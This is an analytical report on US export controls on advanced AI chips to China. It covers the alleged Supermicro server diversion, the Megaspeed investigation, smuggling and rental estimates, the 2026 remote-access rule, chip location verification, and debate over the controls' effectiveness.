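On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men linked to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian server maker: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and director; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026) describes an alleged scheme in which a South-East Asian company ordered servers that were really for Chinese customers.

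Prosecutors say that the South-East Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. Headlines often give that total as the amount smuggled, but prosecutors put a specific figure on diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers allegedly went to China.

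The timing may be due to the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for South-East Asia from mid-May. Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China* quotes a January 2025 message, allegedly by Liaw, about speeding up shipments before the rule took effect. BIS had given companies four months to prepare for that rule, but it allowed only three days in November 2026, which left little time to rush shipments.

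Prosecutors also say the defendants prepared thousands of non-working servers to fool Supermicro's auditors and a Commerce Department officer. An inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels cannot tell such servers from working ones. Turning on a random sample and checking the chips electronically would be a much better test.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including obstruction of justice, according to Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea does not establish the guilt of the other two. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave a trial date of 2 November 2026. Chang was still a fugitive when Sun entered his plea.

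Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. The company says it has cooperated with the government and that the alleged conduct broke its own policies. In August 2026 it said an independent review had found that its current senior managers did not know about the scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, has not been charged with anything. The Commerce and Justice departments confirmed in November 2026 that they were investigating it. Their joint statement, summarised in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, gives this sequence:

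- **2024:** Commerce opened an investigation after noticing signs of possible diversion.
- **May 2025:** investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and BIS agents and Singaporean police made an on-site check. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

聯合新聞網, citing a 2025 New York Times investigation, reports that Megaspeed bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced chips in roughly a year, for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. When US officials visited a Malaysian site in September 2024, some chips were still in their boxes. The officials suspected that these might go to China but had no firm evidence. Nvidia said it had found no sign of diversion, and Megaspeed said it complied fully with US export rules.

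Investigators have to determine whether the chips were shipped to China or stayed in Malaysia. Shipping them to China without a licence would have been a violation. If they stayed in Malaysia and Chinese companies rented them, the arrangement may have been legal, depending on who was behind the purchase and how BIS's older rules apply.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, complained in a letter that the Commerce Department had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The complaint has some merit, because about two years passed between the start of the investigation and the public statement. But investigators may need secrecy to trace goods and witnesses, and Nvidia had already stopped supplying Megaspeed within about a month of the investigators'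 request for records.

### How many chips get through

The joint statement lists 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations since January 2025, involving billions of dollars of chips. Court cases cover only the schemes that investigators found, and some of the charges may fail. Estimates of total smuggling therefore depend on guesses about undetected schemes.

In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the best-known estimate, a very wide range based on press reports and other public evidence. That July, the Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to add up sales of restricted Nvidia chips in China.

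| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of 140,000 |
| Financial Times | Three months in 2025 | At least $1 billion |
| Supermicro indictment | Late April to mid-May 2025 | At least $510 million, alleged |

At $30,000 a chip, the CNAS median would be worth $4.2 billion a year. The Financial Times figure would come to $4 billion a year if sales continued at the same rate. The two amounts are close partly by chance, because they cover different periods and the newspaper's figure is a minimum.

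The Supermicro charges suggest that the newspaper's minimum was well below the true total. If prosecutors are right, one group moved half that minimum in about three weeks, though the newspaper may have counted some of the same servers. The charges also make the bottom of the CNAS range look too low, at least for 2025, because ten thousand chips would be worth about $300 million, less than those three weeks of shipments.

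Smuggled chips may be less useful than the same chips bought legally. Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* that Nvidia argues diverted servers get no official support or software updates. This probably matters more to a small buyer than to a large technology company with its own engineers. None of these estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

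### Renting chips abroad

A company in Hangzhou can train a model on H100s in Malaysia by sending its data and programs over the internet to a data centre there and downloading the result. BIS advised in January 2009 that remote computing services like this fell outside the EAR, and repeated the advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

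Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose quickly among importers of advanced AI chips as BIS tightened its controls on shipments to China. National Law Review (2026) connects the rise to data centres built to serve Chinese customers, and raises the question of why a company would smuggle chips when it could apparently rent them legally.

Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre outside the United States gives, or will give, more than 12 million TPP to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The number of chips this takes depends on the model:

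| Chip | Chips needed to pass 12 million TPP |
|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 758 |
| B200 | 334 |
| B300 | 223 |

The limit is low by industry standards. Ninety-five servers with eight H100s each would exceed it while using about one megawatt of power, excluding cooling. In May 2025 BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts.

A customer below the limit can still train a capable model. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. At the same efficiency, that training would take about five months on 757 chips, the most that stay below the limit. The control would therefore slow a company trying to reproduce a leading model of 2024, and it would be a much greater obstacle to training the far larger models of 2026.

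The limit applies to the combined TPP of "linked data centres", which are sites that share resources and work as a single whole. The links can be digital, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading one cluster over three buildings. Unconnected operators seem to count separately, so a Chinese company could rent a smaller amount from each. This would suit inference better than training, which needs fast links between the chips.

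The control does not cover data centres inside the United States. National Law Review explains that chips installed there have not been exported, so a Chinese company can in principle rent more than 12 million TPP in Virginia without triggering section 744.24. This is an odd result for a rule meant to deny computing power to Chinese companies, although US officials can at least get a court order for the operator's records.

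### What suppliers and operators must check

A server maker used to need information mainly about its customer, but it now also needs to know who rents computing power from that customer and who owns or controls those tenants. According to Holland & Knight, the control can also apply when a tenant that is not Chinese trains an AI model for a Chinese company. A small cloud provider may struggle to discover this, since customers do not usually say whom their models are for.

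A supplier that ships without a licence because none is needed must warn the recipient that a later change of use could require one. The data centre's operator must then monitor its customers, according to the National Law Review. Suppose it rents 500 H100s, about 7.9 million TPP, to a Chinese company. If the customer asks for another 300, the total would be 12.7 million TPP, and the operator would need a licence before agreeing.

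Operators that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale point out that the rule does not say which existing prohibition an operator would break by staying above the limit without a licence. The threat of restrictions may still be enough to make operators that want to keep buying Nvidia chips apply for one.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems applies only if the supplier reports the arrangement and the system is "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. A tool that writes product descriptions does not qualify, because it generates something new.

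The exemption will be hard to check. Customers can use the same chips to sort videos and, later the same day, to train a language model, and an operator that respects its customers' privacy may not be able to tell which they are doing. BIS could ask for records of how the customer used the chips, but it would still depend heavily on the customer's description of its software. The exemption is probably more useful to a large online shop or video company that can set aside a whole cluster for recommendations.

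### Were some rentals already illegal?

BIS's reading of the 2023 rule in section 744.23, under which some rentals were already barred, turns on whether a Chinese-headquartered company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. The new control uses an amount instead of a share, so the two catch different data centres:

| H100s in the data centre | Share rented to Chinese companies | TPP rented | Older control | New control |
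|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 60% | 3.8 million | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 20% | 6.3 million | No | No |
| 10,000 | 20% | 31.7 million | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 60% | 95 million | Yes | Yes |

The table assumes one Chinese customer in each data centre. The smallest centre may be in the worst legal position. Its 240 rented chips are far below the new limit, but under BIS's reading, the original shipment would be a violation if the exporter knew about the customer and had no licence.

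Lawyers dispute that reading. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past rentals significant but "contestable". Legal 500 goes further, stating that US export controls did not bar such rentals before November 2026. BIS's advice from 2009 and 2014 supports the lawyers. However, that advice concerned the computing service, and BIS can reply that section 744.23 regulates the shipment of the chips. That reply is strongest where a Chinese company arranged the whole purchase and took all the capacity, and much weaker for an independent operator whose Chinese customer's share happened to grow from 45% to 55%.

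An operator of the second kind that answers BIS's call to disclose past violations could halve its fine, but would also tell BIS about a rental that a court might find lawful. BIS generally has five years to bring a civil case, so it can still penalize even the earliest shipments under the 2023 rule.

### The five new countries

The new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil deals with physical diversion and applies whatever the buyer plans to do with the chips. It brings the number of countries under a destination requirement to about 45, according to Legal 500.

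In the Supermicro case, the alleged front company could buy servers in South-East Asia without a licence. Under the new rule, officials would examine such a buyer before the supplier shipped anything. False documents might deceive the officials too, but they can compare applications from several suppliers, which no single server maker can do.

The exemption for buyers with an American headquarters or parent does not apply to the data-centre control. An American cloud company can receive chips in Malaysia without a country licence, but it needs permission to rent chips totalling more than 12 million TPP to ByteDance.

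If smugglers move to a sixth country, the Commerce Secretary can add it to the current five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens import restrictions and a lower status under US export rules for countries that tolerate evasion. These threats could persuade a government to investigate local companies, but they could also make it less willing to let American officers in.

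### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act, which legislators introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. This requirement would take effect within six months of the act becoming law. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved to an unauthorised place.

Satellite positioning works poorly inside a data centre, and a determined user can fake the signal. The usual proposal measures delay instead:

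1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within about 500 km. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away and would take at least 26 milliseconds. Radio links are faster, so a cautious verifier would allow 150 km per millisecond, which would still rule out Shenzhen.

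Slow networks can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never closer. A law-abiding operator with a poor connection might therefore fail the test, while a chip in China could pass only if someone stole its key or tampered with the verification system. The method is less precise near a border. A server in Hanoi would have to receive a reply in little more than a millisecond to show that a chip was not in China, and ordinary network equipment can use up much of that time.

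Location checks would have helped with the alleged decoys in the Supermicro case, because a non-working server cannot sign a response. They would have been much less useful for Megaspeed's boxed chips, because a chip without power cannot respond wherever it is. Regulators would need a rule for chips that do not respond, with allowances for spare parts, repairs and secure sites that are not connected to the internet. Location checks also cannot identify who is renting a chip.

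Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software to estimate a chip's location, starting with its Blackwell generation. This suggests that an update could add location checks to some existing chips, although a smuggler would have no reason to install it. Making the checks compulsory could also reduce sales. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, citing American proposals for tracking, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

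The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December 2026. The annual defence bill is the most likely way for Congress to pass a location requirement soon, since Senator Scott has agreed to add two bills on AI chips to it. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report smuggling 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. It would require no new hardware, and it could encourage reports from employees who know that the servers in a warehouse are fake.

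## What the controls have achieved and what they have cost

If the controls work, companies in China should have less computing power than they could otherwise buy, Chinese chipmakers should advance more slowly, and the United States and its allies should keep their lead in AI. Researchers have tried to measure these three effects, but their figures do not separate military users from other users, and BIS justifies the controls mainly by military use. A shortage of chips at Alibaba does not prove a shortage at a Chinese weapons laboratory, which may need far fewer chips and could get them first.

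### How much computing power China has

Researchers usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The estimate relies largely on company figures for legal purchases and Chinese production. For smuggled and rented chips, it uses a simulation that draws each unknown at random from a range of plausible values.

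| Where the computing power came from | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

By these figures, about half of the total came through smuggling or rental. Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C make up more than three-quarters of the Chinese-designed chips, and TSMC reportedly made many of their dies.

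A second ChinaTalk estimate, which worked backwards from what Chinese models need, reached nearly the same total, but the author claimed confidence only within an order of magnitude. News of the Supermicro case alone raised the median estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

Published figures for China's share of the world's AI computing power differ mostly because they count different chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, says Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. This figure excludes smuggled and rented chips. ChinaTalk's count of legally purchased chips and Huawei chips gives a similar share, 5.8% of a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents. That share rises to 9% with smuggled chips and chips from smaller Chinese makers, and to 14% with rented chips as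 well. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and finds that about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States.

The controls do not explain all of that difference. Epoch AI also reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would probably have bought fewer chips anyway. But some of them have had to turn paying customers away. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, cut sales to 20% of their earlier level in January 2026 because it was short of computing power. ByteDance switched off a phone feature of its Doubao model over the Spring Festival holiday to save chips. American companies were also waiting for Nvidia chips, so a shortage alone is weak evidence that the controls had been holding Chinese purchases down.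 The Chinese orders for more than two million H200s are better evidence of that.

The November 2026 rule could reduce the total further. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips will by then make up about a fifth of China's supply, but a third of the computing power suited to training the most advanced models, because they are in larger clusters. Some effects appeared within days. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The Chinese developer Moonshot reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

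### How many AI chips China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI processors in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Because Huawei's processors are much weaker on average, its estimated output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s in computing power, just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The top of Epoch AI's range is 6%. Epoch AI bases the estimate on the memory that Huawei can get.

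| Processor | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 control took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has started making HBM3, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

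For now, HBM seems to be a tighter limit than processor dies, although BIS started controlling processors more than two years before HBM. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Ascend dies, it could make tens of millions a year.

Other estimates differ, partly because they use other units. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300 chips, according to the Hudson Institute. Epoch AI's figure, converted using TPP, is equivalent to about 258,000 B300s, but both groups agree that Huawei is far behind. DIGITIMES expects Chinese companies to ship 2.12 million AI processors in 2026 and to hold about 13% of the world market. That share covers every Chinese maker, and it is much higher than 4% largely because it does not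 adjust for the chips' weaker performance.

Forecasts of China's chip output have also been wrong. In mid-2025 Congress heard a Commerce Department estimate that China could make only 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, while Nvidia told the administration that Huawei alone would sell a million, according to The Wire China's *Nvidia Uses The Specter of Huawei to Make Its Chip Exports Case* (2026). Epoch AI now estimates Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000. Nvidia's forecast was much closer to that total, but the government's may have been closer to what China could have made by itself, since so many of those processors contained foreign dies and memory.

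China's position should improve as its memory makers expand. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is still only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

Huawei and its domestic rivals are gaining market share in China. UBS, a bank, expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expected $12 billion from these chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. In a Bloomberg Intelligence survey covered by Fortune (2026), Chinese executives planned to raise the domestic share of their spending on AI processors from 30% to 46% within a year. But the domestic share would also rise if China imported fewer chips and made no more of its own.

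### How far ahead American models are

An Epoch AI index shows that every leading model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which belongs to the US Commerce Department, found a similar gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) treated models like students sitting an exam. A model with ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *d* with this probability:

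probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

CAISI used the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests to estimate each model's ability and how difficult the tests were. It then compared DeepSeek's V4 with earlier American models and found that V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. V4 looked only two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose to publish. It scored 90% on a well-known set of science questions, against 96% for OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5. On a private software test that CAISI built, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, even without meaning to, so the private result is probably the better measure of the gap. CAISI is part of the department that runs the controls, so it has some interest in the outcome, though it committed to its tests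 before seeing the results. DeepSeek concedes a gap of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was also behind in cyber-attack skills. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so a Chinese model can be behind on average and still have the ability that worries officials.

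Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7%, a much smaller figure, as Caixin Global (2026) reports. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, traces this figure to a website where people compare two models' answers. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point difference means that people prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. The 2.7% figure has little meaning because the scale has no natural zero.

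All these gaps are small next to the difference in computing power. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts that difference at roughly 16 to 1 and the gap between models at six and a half months. (Epoch AI's customs-based shares imply a ratio nearer 7 to 1.) According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress calculated that a 16-fold advantage should give a lead of about 13 months, and attributed the missing half to distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. On that estimate, each of the four doublings in a 16-fold advantage adds a little over three months, so taking away a third of a developer's computing power would set it back about two months. This rough rule may help explain why large differences in chips have led to fairly modest differences in models.

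Zilan Qian of GovAI, a research organisation, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* concludes that the implicit answer is always "more". Without an agreed target, a seven-month lead can count as a success for the controls or as a reason to tighten them.

### What Chinese developers say

At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin of Alibaba gave a Chinese company a less than 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that the gap might be widening. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that executives there named limited computing capacity and US export controls as the main obstacles.

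They had a reason to stress the problem. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) quotes one analyst suggesting that they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips. By June, Tang was much more confident. When Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long".

Statements to investors deserve more weight, because admitting to delays hurts a company. In November 2026 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that its model training would slow. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to a person who spoke to Reuters. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that companies building products on existing models have noticed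 little effect, since few of them train their own.

### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

Several controls had little effect until long after BIS announced them. Until late 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy the H800, which matched the H100 in computing power, and by ChinaTalk's count they bought about 116,000. The HBM stockpile delayed most of the memory control's effect until 2026, and SMIC still uses machines it bought before October 2022. Comparing China before and after October 2022 is therefore a poor way to judge how well the present rules work.

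Beijing was trying to replace foreign chips well before the United States restricted them. It set up its first national chip investment fund in 2014. A third fund followed in May 2024 with $47.5 billion, according to *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn 2026). Some of Huawei's and SMIC's progress would have happened without American controls, but it is hard to say how much.

Different causes overlap in the delay of Zhipu's GLM-5.5, which the company had planned to release in November 2026. A Reuters report in The Business Times attributes part of the delay to American companies' new defences against distillation. The rule on rented chips took effect only on 19 November, so it can hardly explain a delay that was already under way, though it may push the release into 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI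 models* (2026), expects that losing access to American models' answers will first slow the refinement of existing models, while losing chips will slow the large training runs behind new ones.

### Lost sales and other costs

Nvidia says its share of the Chinese market for AI chips has fallen to zero. In fiscal 2025 it sold just over $17 billion there. The H20 licence requirement of April 2025 left it with chips it could not sell, and it took a charge of $4.5 billion. But Beijing blocked purchases of the H20 and the H200 for long periods, so the US controls account for only part of the lost revenue.

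Nvidia could also sell much of its China capacity to other customers. It reported orders worth $500 billion for its newer chips over 2025 and 2026. When it halted H200 production for China in early 2026, it moved capacity to chips for American customers, according to the Institute for Progress. Nvidia therefore lost much less from the closed Chinese market than its earlier sales there suggest.

Nvidia spent about 10% of its revenue on research in fiscal 2025. At that rate, $17 billion of Chinese sales would pay for roughly $1.7 billion of research, but demand elsewhere has more than made up for that. The industry's warning about research budgets is more convincing for companies that make ordinary chips or chipmaking tools, because they cannot count on an AI boom to replace Chinese customers.

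In the best-known study of the wider losses, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2024 that American suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under export controls lost about $130 billion in market value. The suppliers' profits, bank borrowing and employment also fell. They dropped Chinese customers that the controls did not target, and the economists found no sign that they replaced those customers with partners at home or in friendly countries. The study covers export controls on many technologies, so only part of the loss concerns advanced chips.

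There is less evidence on compliance costs. BIS estimates that companies spend little time on forms, but this estimate leaves out the cost of waiting for a licence. A phone maker that misses a selling season because a licence arrives late may lose far more than it spends on lawyers.

Companies in third countries bear some of the costs but have little say in the rules. The Indonesian data centre that lost Moonshot's business is one example. Samsung and SK Hynix lost Chinese customers for HBM and must ask Washington each year for permission to equip their own factories. The MATCH Act could cost ASML sales in China. The companies' governments also police the controls, so these costs can affect how willingly those governments cooperate.

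### The dispute over whether the controls work

David Feith, a former US national security official writing for the Hudson Institute, argues that the controls work because advanced AI benefits from scale and China cannot make enough good chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations agrees. The Council calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. That fits the other estimates, since three million H200s would exceed both ChinaTalk's April total and three years of Huawei's output at its 2026 rate.

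The same analysis overstates Nvidia's lead when it claims that Huawei could increase production a hundredfold by 2027 and still not reach half of Nvidia's output. A hundred times Epoch AI's 2026 figure for Huawei is 88 million H100-equivalents, which is close to what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

Supporters usually add that the controls must be enforced. Enforcement has been poor so far, given how much of China's computing power came from smuggling and rental. The November rule will be a better test. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will apply it strictly. Moonshot is already looking for chips to rent in Europe, and a consultant quoted by Hindustan Times says middlemen may be able to lease capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

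Nvidia argues the opposite. It warned in its report to the administration that if the controls kept it out of China, "Huawei production and sales will soar". Sales have soared, but production has not kept up with demand. Huawei recently raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60%, citing tight component supply, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. Because Huawei cannot fill its existing orders, it would not make fewer chips if Nvidia returned.

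The argument is stronger over the long term. High prices and guaranteed customers give Huawei money to invest, and more users help it fix its software, which is far less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek could not finish training a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese developers will find and report more of these problems if they have no alternative. Chan expects the gap between models to widen in the near term and China to become less vulnerable to supply cuts later.

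In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended selling China weaker chips by saying they would get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, and David Sacks made a similar case. Nvidia sold China about 1.5 million H20s before the April 2025 licence requirement, by ChinaTalk's count. Chinese developers still train their leading models mostly on Nvidia chips. But Huawei raised its own output despite those sales, and Beijing can end the dependence by blocking purchases, as it did with the H20.

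Chinese companies may have become more dependent by renting chips than by buying them. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that Washington might have left cloud access open partly to watch these companies and keep leverage over them. Moonshot, which preferred overseas providers, is now among the companies most exposed to the November rule. But it had trained several strong models before the rule, and Washington loses its leverage once it cuts off access.

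Jordamøn blames the constant policy changes, arguing that each reversal taught Chinese planners not to rely on American chips. The argument has some merit, because a company cannot plan a data centre around an H20 that is legal in March and needs a licence in April. But Beijing's plans go back to 2014, and not every change was a reversal. If BIS had left the 2022 rules alone, Nvidia could have kept selling the H800. Reversals such as the H20 decisions are harder to defend, because they gave Chinese companies a reason to look elsewhere and time to stock up. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) compares bargaining over the controls with enforcing them strictly, and considers a middle course most likely.
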